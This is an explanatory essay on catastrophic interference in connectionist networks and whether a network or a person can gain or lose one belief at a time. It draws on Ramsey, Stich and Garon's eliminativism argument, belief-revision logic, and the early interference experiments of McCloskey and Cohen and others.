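# Catastrophic interference and whether a network can gain or lose one belief at a time

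## What does it mean to gain or lose one belief at a time?

Catastrophic interference is the abrupt and nearly complete loss of old knowledge that can occur when an artificial neural network learns something new. It is a fault that people who build networks have to work around, but it also bears on an older question about the mind. People ordinarily assume that someone can gain or lose a single belief while the rest of their beliefs stay the same. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that a network which keeps all its knowledge in one shared set of connections contains no states that can be gained or lost individually in this way. They concluded that if human memory works like such a network, there are no beliefs.

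Researchers can test part of this question by teaching a network something new and then checking its old answers, and they can do much the same with people. But the results mean little without a clear idea of what counts as gaining or losing one belief.

### Beliefs in use and beliefs in store

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines belief as the attitude a person has, roughly, whenever they take something to be the case. This includes everyday beliefs, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk, even if the person has never thought about the mug. Most philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, a mental state that relates a person to a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. Two people can take different attitudes to the same proposition (one hopes that the train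 will be late, the other fears it), and one person can believe many propositions. Since each belief has its own proposition, it seems natural to count beliefs and to ask what has happened to a particular one.

Ramsey and colleagues asked their readers whether kangaroos are marsupials, and remarked that the readers had surely believed so for years, though this was probably the first time that day the belief had been of any use. While someone is thinking that kangaroos are marsupials, the belief is occurrent. The rest of the time, including when the person is asleep, it is a standing belief. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, explain the distinction in terms of storage. If beliefs are mental representations, an occurrent belief is one whose content is active, for instance in working memory, and a standing belief is one whose content is only stored. They distinguish both from tacit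 beliefs, such as the belief that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States, which most people have never considered but would agree with at once. A tacit belief may have no stored record of its own, so it is a poor test of whether beliefs can be gained or lost one at a time.

The dispute is about standing beliefs, which a person holds even when not thinking about them. Someone who forgets where the keys are has lost a belief of this kind. In a network, the connection strengths are what lasts from one question to the next, so they are the obvious place to look for standing beliefs.

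### How a network stores what it knows

A network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit has an activation, a number often between 0 and 1. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the usual rule that one unit's influence on another is the first unit's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. For example, a unit with activation 1 passes on 0.02 through a connection of weight 0.02. The receiving unit adds up its inputs, in many networks adds a constant of its own called a bias, and converts the total into its own activation, usually with an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1.

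Units come in layers. The input units hold a coded version of the question, and the output units hold the answer. Between them there may be a layer of hidden units, which represent neither. Activation passes forward from layer to layer, and the weights and biases determine the output.

Nobody has to set the weights by hand. Training usually starts from random weights. The modeller presents an example, compares the network's output with the correct one, and lets a learning rule adjust each weight a little so as to shrink the error. For a network without hidden units, the standard rule is the delta rule:

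change in weight = learning rate × (desired output − actual output) × activation of the input unit

If the output is too low, the difference in the brackets is positive, and every connection from an active input unit gets stronger. Connections from inactive input units do not change, because the last term is zero. Corrections are harder to calculate with hidden units, because no one has specified what their activations should be. Backpropagation, the method that made such networks trainable in the 1980s, calculates how much each hidden unit contributed to the error and sends a correction back through the layers. The steps are small, so the modeller normally runs the whole set of examples through the network many times.

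A trained network's knowledge is in its weights (and biases), and it can be stored there in two quite different ways. In a localist network, one unit might stand for dogs and another for fur, and a strong connection between them could count as the network's record that dogs have fur. In distributed storage, each item depends on many weights, and each weight helps store many items. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, describes the information as superposed, meaning that the same units and weights hold what the network needs to recognise many different patterns.

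### The argument of 1990

Philosophers use "folk psychology" to mean the everyday understanding of people through mental states such as beliefs, desires and hopes. Eliminativism is the view that these states do not exist. According to Stich and Ravenscroft (1993) in *What is Folk Psychology?*, eliminativists typically also claim that words like "belief" are terms in a common-sense theory, that this theory is seriously mistaken, and that a mature science of the mind will not use those terms. The standard comparison is with phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning released.

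Showing that a theory is mistaken is not enough to show that the things it describes do not exist. Ptolemy's astronomy was wrong about how the planets move, but nobody concludes that the planets he described do not exist. Ramsey and colleagues accepted this. On their account, it depends on whether the new theory contains anything that could plausibly be identified with the old theory's entities, and they admitted that this is a judgement call. So they needed some feature of belief so central that nothing without it could count as a belief.

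The feature they chose is propositional modularity, a name they took from a 1983 book by Stich. It has three parts. First, beliefs are functionally discrete, meaning they are distinct from one another in how they work. Second, beliefs have meaning, and they have their causes and effects because of what they mean. For example, someone who believes that snow in the mountains makes the train late, and who learns that there is snow in the mountains, will typically come to believe that the train will be late. Third, beliefs play a causal role, producing other beliefs and eventually behaviour.

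Functional discreteness matters most here. Ramsey and colleagues introduced it with the story of Henry, who wakes from a nap and has forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. They chose this story because nobody finds it incoherent. They did not claim that beliefs are independent of one another. A person who knew nothing about cars, keys or refrigerators could not have believed what Henry believed, and someone who learns where the keys are may well also conclude that they are not in the ignition. (How far logic limits separate change is another question.) But with the background knowledge in place, we ordinarily think a person can gain or lose one belief while the rest stay the same.

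Older models of memory fit Henry's case easily. Ramsey and colleagues drew a semantic network in the style of the psychologists Collins and Quillian, in which each proposition has its own node with labelled links to the concepts it involves. This kind of network is a diagram of labelled links and has no trained weights. Deleting one node and its links removes one proposition and leaves everything else intact. A search through the model can also finish without reaching the node for "cats have paws", so we can tell which stored propositions took part.

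For contrast, they built a small distributed network, Network A, with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. They trained it to classify sixteen propositions as true or false. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and six were false, such as "Cats have fins". They encoded each proposition as sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 followed by 00001111. They used backpropagation until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also correctly classified two propositions that were not in its training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

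Network A has no node that could be deleted to remove only the record that dogs have fur. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as is usual, the network has 68 weights and 5 biases. The published codes allow a rough count of how many weights the propositions share. "Dogs have fur" activates eight input units, and so uses 32 of the 64 weights between the input and hidden layers. "Dogs have paws" also uses 32, and 24 of them are the same. The first two digits are ones in all sixteen strings, so the network uses the eight weights leading out of the first two input units in every answer.

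Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the addition would appear as one more node. But the differences between Network A and Network B were many and widespread, and they did not correspond to the extra proposition. Ramsey and colleagues also concluded that either network could model a person who believes that dogs have fur, as could any number of others trained on a few propositions more or fewer, yet these networks share nothing that can be described in terms of units and weights. The people who believe that dogs have fur form a genuine kind in everyday psychology, but they would be an unrelated assortment in a psychology built on such networks.

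### Three things "functionally discrete" can mean

Henry is only one of the cases in the 1990 paper, and the others bring out something different.

When someone has two reasons for an action, and either would have been enough, people ordinarily suppose that there is still a fact about which one moved them. Suppose Alice went to her office wanting both to send e-mail from there and to talk to her research assistant, who she believed would be in. Either reason would have been enough, but perhaps only the wish to see her assistant moved her that morning. The same applies to inferences. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, so he could infer from either belief that the butler is lying. He may have relied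 only on his belief about the train, even though he has long known that the hotel is closed.

These two stories concern which stored beliefs have an effect on a given occasion, which may be called separate causal activity. No belief is gained or lost in them. Henry's nap is a case of one-at-a-time change, in which a belief comes or goes while all beliefs not rationally connected with it stay the same. When Ramsey and colleagues complained that Network A has no distinct part for any particular proposition, they meant that it lacks separate storage, in which each belief has its own identifiable piece of the system. The paper uses the same label for all three.

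Later writers have focused on different parts of the argument. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, explains functional discreteness as the claim that it makes sense to talk of gaining or losing beliefs one at a time. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, took the argument to be about causal activity. On their reading, if the units and connections encoding one representation are active, then so is every other representation they encode. They offered a counterexample to this claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* likewise summarises the complaint as a lack of causally distinct structures that stand for specific states of affairs.

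The choice matters because a system can have one of these properties without another. Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. In molecular genetics, the gene is a distinct item with a distinct effect on the organism, but the complex of chemical structures that makes it up may have no separate role in biochemistry. Similarly, a person might gain and lose beliefs one at a time even if no part of the brain belongs to any one of them. That seems right, and it could be true of a network too. A training step could change every weight in Network A by just the amounts that flip one answer and leave the other fifteen alone. The network would then have one-at-a-time change without separate storage. It would still be unclear whether it had separate causal activity, since the same weights would help produce many answers.

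Interference is a change in performance on old items caused by learning new ones. To measure it, one tests the old items, teaches the new ones, and tests the old items again. The results are direct evidence only about whether beliefs can change one at a time. They can't show, for example, whether Clouseau reasoned from his belief about the train or his belief about the hotel. They are indirect evidence about whether beliefs are stored separately. Heavy interference is hard to reconcile with separate storage, but a network that showed no interference might still have all its beliefs mixed together in the same weights.

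### Two finished networks

Henry's beliefs change over time, but Ramsey and colleagues compared only the end states of Network A and Network B. Network B had all seventeen propositions in its training set from the beginning, so it did not gain "Fish have eggs" after learning the other sixteen. They never took the trained Network A and taught it one more proposition.

We can learn little about one-at-a-time change from those end states. The two networks' answers on the propositions they were trained on fit folk psychology fairly well, since both get the original sixteen right and one also gets a seventeenth. The widespread differences are in the weights, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, networks that start from different random weights often learn the same task equally well and still end up with very different connections. Two copies of Network A trained on the same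 sixteen propositions could therefore have different weights throughout and still have learned exactly the same things.

To test whether Network A can gain one belief at a time, one could train it further on "Fish have eggs" alone until its output for that proposition passes 0.9, then retest it on the original sixteen. If all sixteen answers are unchanged, the network has gained one item and kept the rest, however its weights have changed. If it now accepts "Fish have legs" or no longer accepts "Dogs have fur", the new training has altered other items too. The 1990 paper contains no such test, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

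What such a test would show about people depends on how the network is meant to model human psychology. In his 1994 review, Stich distinguished two readings. On the modest reading, only the trained network is meant to resemble a human mind, and training is just a convenient way to get the weights right. On the developmentally realistic reading, the training process is also supposed to resemble human learning. Stich doubted the realistic reading, partly because backpropagation is implausible as both psychology and neuroscience. But interference happens during training, so anyone who draws conclusions from it about human belief has to assume that the network changes in at least some way that people do, and the modest reading does not include that assumption.

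Ramsey and colleagues argued that if networks of this sort turn out to be the right model of human memory, then there are no beliefs. They took no position on whether any such model is correct, saying it was too early to tell. Their argument covers only networks in which storage is widely distributed and the hidden units cannot easily be interpreted as symbols. The networks' builders must also offer them as accounts of cognition itself, competing with models like the semantic network, rather than as accounts of the mechanisms that implement it. Ramsey and colleagues recognised that a reader who finds it absurd to deny that there are beliefs can use the same argument to conclude that the networks are the wrong model.

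One objection they recorded concerns learning. If Henry is told that the keys are in the refrigerator, he will remember it without the massive retraining that a network like theirs would need to take in a new proposition. They defended the networks on other points, but their general answer was that their conditional claim holds even if the networks fail as models of memory. That is logically correct, and it means that evidence of interference could be used in two ways. Severe interference in a network would support the claim that it cannot gain or lose beliefs one at a time. But people can remember a piece of news for life after hearing it once, and they seldom lose old memories by acquiring new ones, so the same result would also be a reason to doubt that human memory is a network of that kind.

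## How independent does common sense take beliefs to be?

If losing one belief means that nothing else changes, people cannot do it either. Egan made this point with her own version of the nap story, in which Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone. He must then also have forgotten that he unplugged something and that nobody can currently reach him by phone. People ordinarily count these as different beliefs, so Egan doubted that anyone strictly gains or loses one at a time. She treated this as a qualification and still granted that folk psychology is committed to something like propositional modularity.

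Henry loses the extra beliefs because he has lost the belief they rested on. "I unplugged something" follows from "I unplugged the phone", though he would still believe it if he also remembered unplugging the toaster. "Nobody can reach me by phone" needs further premises, for example that he has no other phone. "I unplugged something" may only ever have been a tacit belief, with no stored record of its own to lose, but Henry's answer to "Did you unplug anything?" changes either way, and an experimenter can check that answer.

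Ramsey, Stich and Garon allowed that related beliefs may come in clusters, but added that someone may gain one belief without the rest of its cluster. They wrote that, on the everyday view, someone can have believed for a long time that the keys are in the refrigerator and still go on searching the bedroom. On this view, then, related beliefs can change together but need not. Unrelated beliefs would not be expected to change, so someone who learns where the keys are would not be expected to forget who wrote *Hamlet*.

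### Holism about evidence and about content

Holism about belief is the view that beliefs depend on one another in groups. The best-known version concerns evidence. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, argued that experience never tests a statement about the world on its own, only together with many others. When experience conflicts with what we believe, something has to change, and because of the logical connections between statements, changing one means changing others. We have a great deal of choice about which. We can keep even a statement about what is in plain view if we are willing to plead hallucination or amend the laws of logic. (Philosophers now call this picture the web of belief, though Quine's images in 1951 were a fabric and a field of force.)

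Quine also described revisions that are nearly local, so his view is less opposed to one-at-a-time change than it sounds. Some experiences would lead us to reconsider only the statement that there are brick houses on Elm Street and others on the same topic, because we tend to disturb the whole system as little as possible. His thesis is also about how people revise beliefs in response to evidence, and Henry got no new evidence during his nap. He forgot something, and Quine's argument doesn't rule out a memory disappearing for no reason.

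Another version of holism concerns what it takes to have a particular belief. Donald Davidson considered belief from the standpoint of a radical interpreter, someone who has to work out what a stranger means and believes without knowing the language. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, he thought that attributing beliefs correctly requires sensitivity to norms of coherence and rationality. It is hard to see how such an interpreter could credit a stranger with a belief about car keys if nothing else the stranger said or did fitted with it.

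Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, used a moderate holism of this kind against the 1990 argument. He agreed that we can sensibly say one belief led to an action and another did not. But a belief explains an action only against a large background of skills, beliefs and desires, and if that background changed significantly, the belief's content and causal role would change too. So common sense treats beliefs as discrete only to a degree, and Corbí thought networks could be discrete to a similar degree, partly because a network can store most new inputs with only a fairly small change to its existing connections. That is an empirical claim, and even if true, it supports his view only if the network still gives its old answers after the change.

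### Mrs T

Stich, who co-wrote the 1990 paper, had earlier supported holism about content with the somewhat idealised case of Mrs T, a woman who had worked for his family when he was a child (*Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, 1983). The assassination of President McKinley in 1901 had shocked her deeply, and she still often talked about it in her sixties. In her seventies her memory began to fail, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. She first had trouble with recent events, then forgot the difference between the Senate and the House, and eventually forgot what a president does and who George Washington was. Some weeks before her death, when asked what had happened to McKinley, she could still say that he was assassinated, but she could not say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination is, or what dying is.

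Almost everyone Stich asked said that Mrs T no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. Stich imagined beliefs as sentences on a tiny screen in the brain. In this picture, her disease wipes nearly all the sentences but leaves "McKinley was assassinated". If someone restored the others, this one would interact with them just as it used to. A theory that identifies a belief by its potential causes and effects therefore implies that she never lost it.

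Stich relied here on the reactions of people he had asked informally. Hewson, a cognitive scientist at Edinburgh, later presented empirical evidence that everyday psychology favours a narrow account of belief, contrary to Stich's claim. If that finding extends to cases of memory loss, the verdict on Mrs T is less secure than he thought.

Even people who accept that she no longer believes McKinley was assassinated will struggle to say when she stopped. In the book's next chapter, *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich concluded that there was no such moment, and that her belief became less and less the belief that McKinley was assassinated. He proposed that when we say two people believe the same thing, we are judging how similar their beliefs are, partly by comparing the surrounding beliefs. How similar they must be, he thought, depends on our purposes. Suppose a child can recite E = mc² but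 knows no physics. Quiz-show producers looking for a question she can't answer will say she knows that E = mc², but someone who needs her to solve a problem with the equation will say she doesn't.

Mrs T could not keep a belief about an assassination once she had forgotten what assassination and death are. Her case doesn't rule out losing that one belief earlier and keeping the rest, since many people know what an assassination is but have forgotten what happened to McKinley. If every belief gets some of its content from the others, losing one will alter the rest slightly, but on Stich's account they will still be similar enough for us to call them the same beliefs.

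The case also matters for testing, because a right answer is weak evidence of a belief if the person or network can no longer answer related questions. If Network A still classified "Dogs have fur" as true but got everything else about dogs and fur wrong, it would be in much the same state as Mrs T. If beliefs can fade, any count of lost beliefs will also depend on a cut-off, such as the 0.9 that Network A uses for a true proposition.

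### Giving up a belief in logic

Holism implies that beliefs change together, but not which ones have to. Logicians have studied that question for an idealised believer since the 1970s and 1980s. The dominant theory is the AGM model, named after the initials of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who presented it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). The model represents what someone believes as a set of sentences K, and assumes that K is closed, meaning that it contains everything that follows from it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic of Belief Revision*). Expansion adds a sentence and its consequences. Contraction removes a sentence and enough others that the rest do not imply it. Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever is needed to keep the set consistent.

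In the train example, let p be "there is snow in the mountains" and q be "the train will be late". A traveller believes p and "if p then q", and so believes q. Then she stops believing q, perhaps because a friend who knows the line doubts it. Since p and the conditional together imply q, she must also give up at least one of them, but logic alone does not determine which.

The AGM construction makes the choice explicit. It starts from the remainders, which are the largest subsets of K that do not imply q. Suppose the language contains only p, q and their logical combinations, and K is everything that follows from p and "if p then q". There are then exactly two remainders:

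- everything that follows from p, which keeps the snow and drops the conditional
- everything that follows from "if p then q" together with "if q then p", which keeps the conditional and drops the snow

A selection function picks the best remainder or remainders, and the traveller keeps whatever the selected remainders share. If the function selects both, she loses her belief about the snow and the conditional, and keeps only "if q then p" and its consequences. The logic of p and q doesn't determine the selection. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, so that a person gives up a single fact more readily than a law of nature. If the conditional rests on a well-established regularity about snow and trains, then under his proposal the traveller would normally give up her belief about the snow.

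A set of beliefs is closed if it contains everything that follows from its members, and such a set can never lose exactly one belief and stay closed. Suppose a closed set K contains q, "the train will be late", and let r be any other sentence, such as "it is Tuesday". K then also contains "q or r" and "q or not r", since both follow from q. Together those two sentences imply q, because the train will be late whether or not it is Tuesday. Anyone who gives up q must therefore also give up at least one of them. This is true even of a perfect reasoner with a separate record for every sentence, so it would be unfair to require a network to lose exactly one belief.

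Closure is an idealisation, since nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. The philosopher Isaac Levi took a closed set to describe what a person is committed to believing. A belief base is closer to what a person might store. It need not be closed, and it lists only the beliefs that someone holds in their own right, from which the rest can be derived.

Two people can have the same commitments and different bases. Suppose Anna's base contains p (it will snow) and q (the train will be late), because she saw the snow forecast and separately heard an announcement that the train would be late. Ben's contains p and "if p then q". In standard logic the two bases have the same consequences. If both learn that the forecast was wrong and delete p, Anna still believes that the train will be late, but Ben no longer has a reason to believe it. So to tell which other beliefs someone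 should give up, we need to know what each belief rests on as well as what they believe.

Regaining a belief raises a similar problem. The AGM model includes a postulate called Recovery, which requires that removing a belief and then putting it back restores every belief lost in the removal. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, discovers that the book is a historical novel, and stops believing even that she had a child. Later a reliable source tells them that she did have one. Recovery requires them to believe in both the son and the daughter again, although the new information is no reason to believe in a daughter. A belief base can avoid this. If the base listed only the son and the daughter, the reader deletes both and later adds only that Cleopatra had a child.

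### A test for side changes

The objection in the Cleopatra case is to a side effect that the new information does not justify. The same objection applies to severe withdrawal, a form of contraction that logicians developed to avoid Recovery. Of any two beliefs that are not logical truths, at least one cannot be given up by severe withdrawal without losing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this highly implausible. A scholar who believes that her car is parked in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give up either belief and keep the other.

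We can hold networks and people to the same standard. When a system gains a belief, other changes are acceptable if the new belief and the system's existing beliefs together give a reason for them. When it loses a belief, it may also lose beliefs that rested on that one. Any other change counts against the claim that it can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. The acceptable changes are not required, because on the common-sense view a man can believe that the keys are in the refrigerator and still search the bedroom. A system that fails to draw an obvious conclusion may be a poor reasoner, but that does not show that its beliefs are inseparable.

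Suppose someone learns an aunt's phone number and notices that it starts with the same digits as the dentist's, or that it contains no even digits. The person has good grounds for these additional beliefs, since they are inferred from the number, so they are no reason to deny that the person learned the number individually. It would be different if learning the aunt's number made the person forget the dentist's number or believe that the dentist had moved, because the aunt's number is no reason for either change.

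The line is not always this clear, because evidential support comes in degrees and depends on background beliefs. Learning that robins lay eggs is a good reason to expect that sparrows do, a weaker reason to expect that snakes do, and no reason to expect that cats do. We can ask a person why they changed their mind, but we can't ask a small network, so the experimenter has to decide which changes would be reasonable. A network may also pass the test by making reasonable changes without anything like inference, so passing shows only that the pattern of changes is acceptable.

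When several responses are equally reasonable, as with the snow and the conditional, an experimenter should accept any of them. Small shifts are harder to judge. If new training lowers Network A's output for "Dogs have fur" from 0.96 to 0.91, the network still gives the right answer, but it may have partly lost the belief. On Stich's view of Mrs T, beliefs can be partly lost, so it is better to measure how far each old answer has moved than only to count those that have crossed a threshold.

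An experimenter can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing old and new items that have no bearing on each other, like the parked car and *The Tempest*. Any substantial change in the old answers is then unwarranted, and the experimenter doesn't have to decide how much one belief supports another.

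## What did the first experiments on catastrophic interference find?

In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen (1989) taught a network to add one to other numbers, then taught it to add two, repeatedly checking whether it could still add one. After two passes through the new sums, it got fewer than a third of the old ones right. Sums are good material for this test because learning that 2 + 4 = 6 gives no reason to doubt that 1 + 4 = 5. Researchers who worked with networks already knew that new learning could disturb old knowledge, but they had sometimes described the problem as mild or easy to avoid.

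### Adding one, then adding two

The network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, with each layer fully connected to the next. That makes 2,600 weights, compared with 68 in Network A. Each of the two numbers in a sum had twelve input units, and four more units coded the operation. For each number, three neighbouring units of the twelve were on: units 1 to 3 for zero, units 2 to 4 for one, units 3 to 5 for two, and so on. The output used the same code, with twelve units for the tens digit and twelve for the final digit.

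Similar sums therefore had similar codes. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 4 each switched on seven units, six of them shared. The correct outputs were also similar, since the codes for 5 and 6 shared two of their three units. The network still learned all the simple additions when McCloskey and Cohen drew practice problems at random from the whole set, and it learned the multiplications too.

In the main experiment, McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the "ones", the 17 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. They continued until every output unit was within 0.1 of its target, which took about 35 passes through the set. They then trained it only on the 17 "twos", testing it on both sets during this training. They counted an output as correct if it matched the pattern for the right answer more closely than the pattern for any other possible answer.

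The network had needed about 35 passes to master the ones, but it lost them much faster once it was trained on the twos. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastropic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, worked from the paper before it was published. They report that the score on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos and to 30% after two, and Murre (1992), in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*, gives the same figures. The score was down to about 20% within five passes and 1% within ten. By the fifteenth, the network got none of the ones right, though it did learn the twos.

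The result was easy to reproduce. Hetherington and Seidenberg built the same network and ran it five times, with 16 sums in each set. On average, it got 8.6 of the 16 ones sums right (54%) after one pass through the twos sums, and 2.8 (18%) after five passes, close to the original scores.

Two of McCloskey and Cohen's sums, 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, belonged to both the ones and the twos. Training on them continued with the same answers, yet the network did much worse on them during the first passes through the twos. (Murre's account says McCloskey and Cohen left these two sums out of the twos, but that would have left only 15 twos. Hetherington and Seidenberg did keep the sets separate in their version.) The new training confirmed the old answers for these sums, so it can hardly have been a reason to give them up.

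The other ones were just as compatible with the new material. In AGM terms, learning the twos required only expansion, which adds beliefs without removing any, so every loss in this experiment was unwarranted.

### A second list of words

McCloskey and Cohen could not directly compare the network's learning of sums with people's, so they also simulated a well-known memory experiment. In *"Fate" of First-Learned Associations in Transfer Theory*, Barnes and Underwood (1959) had people learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal". The participants then learned a new list that paired the same syllables with different adjectives. Psychologists call this an A-B, A-C design, because the cue A stays the same while its partner changes from B to C. As people practised the new list, they gradually forgot more of the old one.

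In the simulation, part of the input coded the syllable and another part the list being asked about, so each syllable could have two correct answers, one for each list. The network learned every pair when McCloskey and Cohen trained it on both lists together, but it lost the old pairs when they trained it on the old list and then the new one. After the same amount of new learning, people were still about 50% correct on the old list, while the network was near zero. Given a syllable and the code for the old list, it tended to produce something like the adjective from the new list.

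The people in this experiment also forgot things for no good reason. Learning a new partner for "dax" on the second list gave them no evidence about its partner on the first, yet they became unable to recall about half of the old pairs. If changing one belief at a time required having no unwarranted losses at all, people couldn't do it either. The participants and the network differed in how much they forgot and how suddenly.

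McCloskey and Cohen tried to reduce the interference by changing the number of hidden units and the learning rate, giving the network extra training on the old list, freezing some of its weights, and using targets of 0 and 1 instead of 0.1 and 0.9. None of these changes helped enough. Hetherington and Seidenberg got much the same results with 13, 25 and 50 hidden units. When Murre increased the hidden layer of a different network from 5 units to 20, recall got slightly worse, if anything. Today's networks are far larger, but according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), deep networks still tend to forget catastrophically what they learned before when they learn something new.

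In both experiments, the network could learn the old and new items when it trained on them together, so some setting of its weights gave the right answer to every question. But when it started with weights that were right for the old items and practised only the new ones, it did not reach such a setting. McCloskey and Cohen concluded that at least some interference will occur whenever new learning alters weights that old knowledge depends on, and that more new learning causes more interference.

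### Items learned singly

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, independently found similar losses in networks that had to recognise items. The networks were encoders, which learn to reproduce their input at the output after passing it through a hidden layer. A good copy counts as a sign that the network has already been trained on the item. Ratcliff trained the networks on items in sequence, as people study them in recognition experiments, and the networks quickly forgot even well-learned items. One trial with new material did significant damage. The output for an old item was often a blend of the old pattern and the new one, which is not much like Henry's loss of a single belief.

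Ratcliff's networks also had trouble telling old items from new. People generally get better at this the more they study, but in his models the ability declined with learning, or rose at some stages and fell at others. This could happen in an encoder because a network that becomes good at copying patterns will also make good copies of patterns it has never met, so a good copy is little evidence that an item is familiar. Such a network fails the test for side changes in another way, because learning some items makes it treat others as familiar although it never studied them.

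The losses also depended on how many items the network learned at once. Ratcliff's larger networks retained items learned in groups better than items learned singly, although losses were heavy even for the groups. This is a problem for the hope that networks can acquire beliefs one at a time, because learning items singly is the closest these experiments come to how people pick up news.

Murre simulated a network with eight inputs, five hidden units and eight outputs, which had to reproduce ten patterns of eight random numbers each. He trained it on each pattern alone until its output matched almost perfectly (a correlation above 0.99), then moved on to the next without returning to earlier ones. When he tested all ten patterns at the end, the network did worse than an untrained network, which would have scored 0.863 on average. That baseline is high because all the numbers are positive.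 When Murre trained the network on five patterns together and then on the other five, it still forgot a good deal, but less.

Hetherington and Seidenberg thought that the arithmetic experiment exaggerated the problem, but they took Ratcliff's results more seriously. They pointed out that people in a recognition experiment do see simple, unrelated items in strict order, too quickly to rehearse them much. Ratcliff's models were trained under roughly the same conditions, and none of them behaved like people.

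### Was the old knowledge gone?

Most of these scores come from tests of exact recall, in which the experimenter presents an old question and checks whether the network still gives the old answer. Answers can be marked by closest match or, more strictly, by requiring every output unit to be on the correct side of 0.5. By either standard, a network can get an answer wrong while its weights still hold something useful, much as people often can't recite an old phone number but would relearn it quickly.

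Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced a measure of what remains of forgotten material in his 1885 book on memory. The learner studies the material again, and the experimenter records how much less time or effort this takes than learning it from scratch. This reduction, known as savings, shows that some trace remained.

Hetherington and Seidenberg applied the idea to the arithmetic network. They trained it on the ones for 40 passes and then on the twos for 40 more, and it forgot most of the ones. Then they trained it on a mixture of ones and "threes", nearly all of which were new to it. If training on the twos had completely erased the ones, the network should have relearned the ones no faster than it learned the threes. Instead, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes over the first 25 passes. A control network that learned ones and threes together from the start did equally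 well on both, so the ones were not simply easier.

They also stressed how quickly the network relearned the ones. Its score rose from 12.5% to 86.3% after three passes of retraining, and to 97.5% after five. But over those five passes it performed about as well on the threes, which were unfamiliar, and a surviving memory of the ones can't explain that. The fast relearning is therefore weaker evidence of savings than it looks. Perhaps practice with any sums had taught the network something about how the codes for numbers relate to each other. The difference between the ones and the threes over the longer period is better evidence.

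Savings soon became a common measure of forgetting. In *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, French reported that all the speakers at a 1993 workshop used it. But later work also found cases where the network did not relearn quickly, so a trace of the earlier learning does not always survive.

A trace is not the same as a belief. Suppose Henry has forgotten that his keys are in the refrigerator, but would remember more easily than a stranger after being told once more. We would still say that he has forgotten, since he won't go to the refrigerator to get them. The network is in a similar state after training on the twos, because it gets most of the ones wrong and will until someone retrains it. Savings show that the weights still carried information about the old sums. They do not show that the network kept its old beliefs while gaining new ones, if it had beliefs at all.

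### How close is this to adding one belief?

Hetherington and Seidenberg mainly objected to the order of training. McCloskey and Cohen had trained the network on the ones sums and then the twos sums because they thought this was closer to how children learn than shuffling all the sums together. But school worksheets mix new problems with old problems, and teachers go back over earlier material. When Hetherington and Seidenberg phased new sums in while phasing old sums out, the network retained most of the ones sums.

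This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a model of schooling. It is weaker when applied to the word lists, because Barnes and Underwood's participants did learn one list after the other, and weaker still when applied to a single belief. When someone tells Henry where the keys are, nobody also reminds him of the capital of France and everything else he knows. He has to learn the new fact without outside help in keeping the old ones, as a network does when it is trained on a new fact alone.

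The networks were also at a disadvantage because they started from random weights and had been trained only on the list they had just learned, while adults come to a new fact with a great deal of relevant knowledge. That may matter, because Hetherington told the 1993 workshop that interference almost vanished in networks first trained on a large body of similar items.

The amount of new material is a more serious difference. Nobody in these experiments took a trained network, taught it one new fact and retested everything else. McCloskey and Cohen replaced one list with another, and they concluded that more new learning does more damage, so this was a harsher test than adding one belief. Even so, the score fell to 57% after the network had been trained on each of the 17 new sums only once, though we can't infer from this what one new sum would have done. Murre's network learned its patterns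 one at a time, but he tested it only after the tenth, when most of the earlier patterns had been followed by several others.

Hetherington and Seidenberg came closest to testing a single item, using a network that Seidenberg and McClelland had built to convert the spelling of words into their pronunciation. After 250 passes through 2,897 one-syllable words, it could pronounce "tint" correctly. They then trained it on "pint" alone, 20 times in a row, and tested "tint" after each trial. The network's error on "tint" went up, even though learning to say "pint" is no reason to say "tint" differently. Only two more trials on "tint" brought the error below its starting level. Hetherington and Seidenberg had picked "tint" because its spelling is so similar to that of "pint", so their test leaves open whether words that look nothing like "pint" changed at all. It also leaves open whether the network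 would have started to mispronounce "tint", because they measured the error in its output, which can rise well before the pronunciation is wrong.

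## Why does learning one thing disturb another in shared weights?

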